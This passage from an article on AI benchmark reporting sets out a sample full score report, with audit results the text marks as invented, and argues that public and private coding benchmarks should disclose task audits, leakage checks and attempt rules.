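A report of a score should also name the exact model. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* attributes the 80.3% score on SWE-Bench Pro to Fable 5, while R&D World attributes it to Mythos 5.

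A full report for the model in the correction example might look like this, with invented audit results:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Score | 330 of 500 tasks (66.0% ± 4.2 for the choice of tasks) |
| Setup | Exact model version, effort setting, scaffold, and time and memory limits |
| Attempts | One run per task, no feedback from hidden tests, timeouts count as failures |
| Audit | Two engineers reviewed every task and found 100 faulty; labels published |
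| Hidden requirements | A list, by task, of names and values that the tests require but the agent can't infer |
| Leakage checks | No network access or later project history; trajectories searched for copied fixes |
| Score on sound tasks | 290 of 400 (72.5% ± 4.4) |
| Corrected estimate | 74.7% ± 9.1, from 200 patches reviewed by hand |

The score on sound tasks leaves out the faulty ones, which may be easier or harder than the rest. The corrected estimate covers all 500 tasks but depends on the reviewers' judgment of 200 patches. Publishing both scores lets a reader see whether the conclusion depends on the method.

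Publishing the hidden requirements could let future models learn them in training. The benchmark's developers can avoid giving any model an advantage by adding the requirements to the task text, but they would then have to rerun the agents.

Ganhotra wants the same standard for companies' private benchmarks. OpenAI reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", compared with 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but gave no results for other companies' models and did not explain how it chose or checked the tasks. A company can keep its tasks secret to prevent leaks and still publish how many there are, the audit results and the rules for attempts. An outside auditor with access to the tasks could then check those claims.
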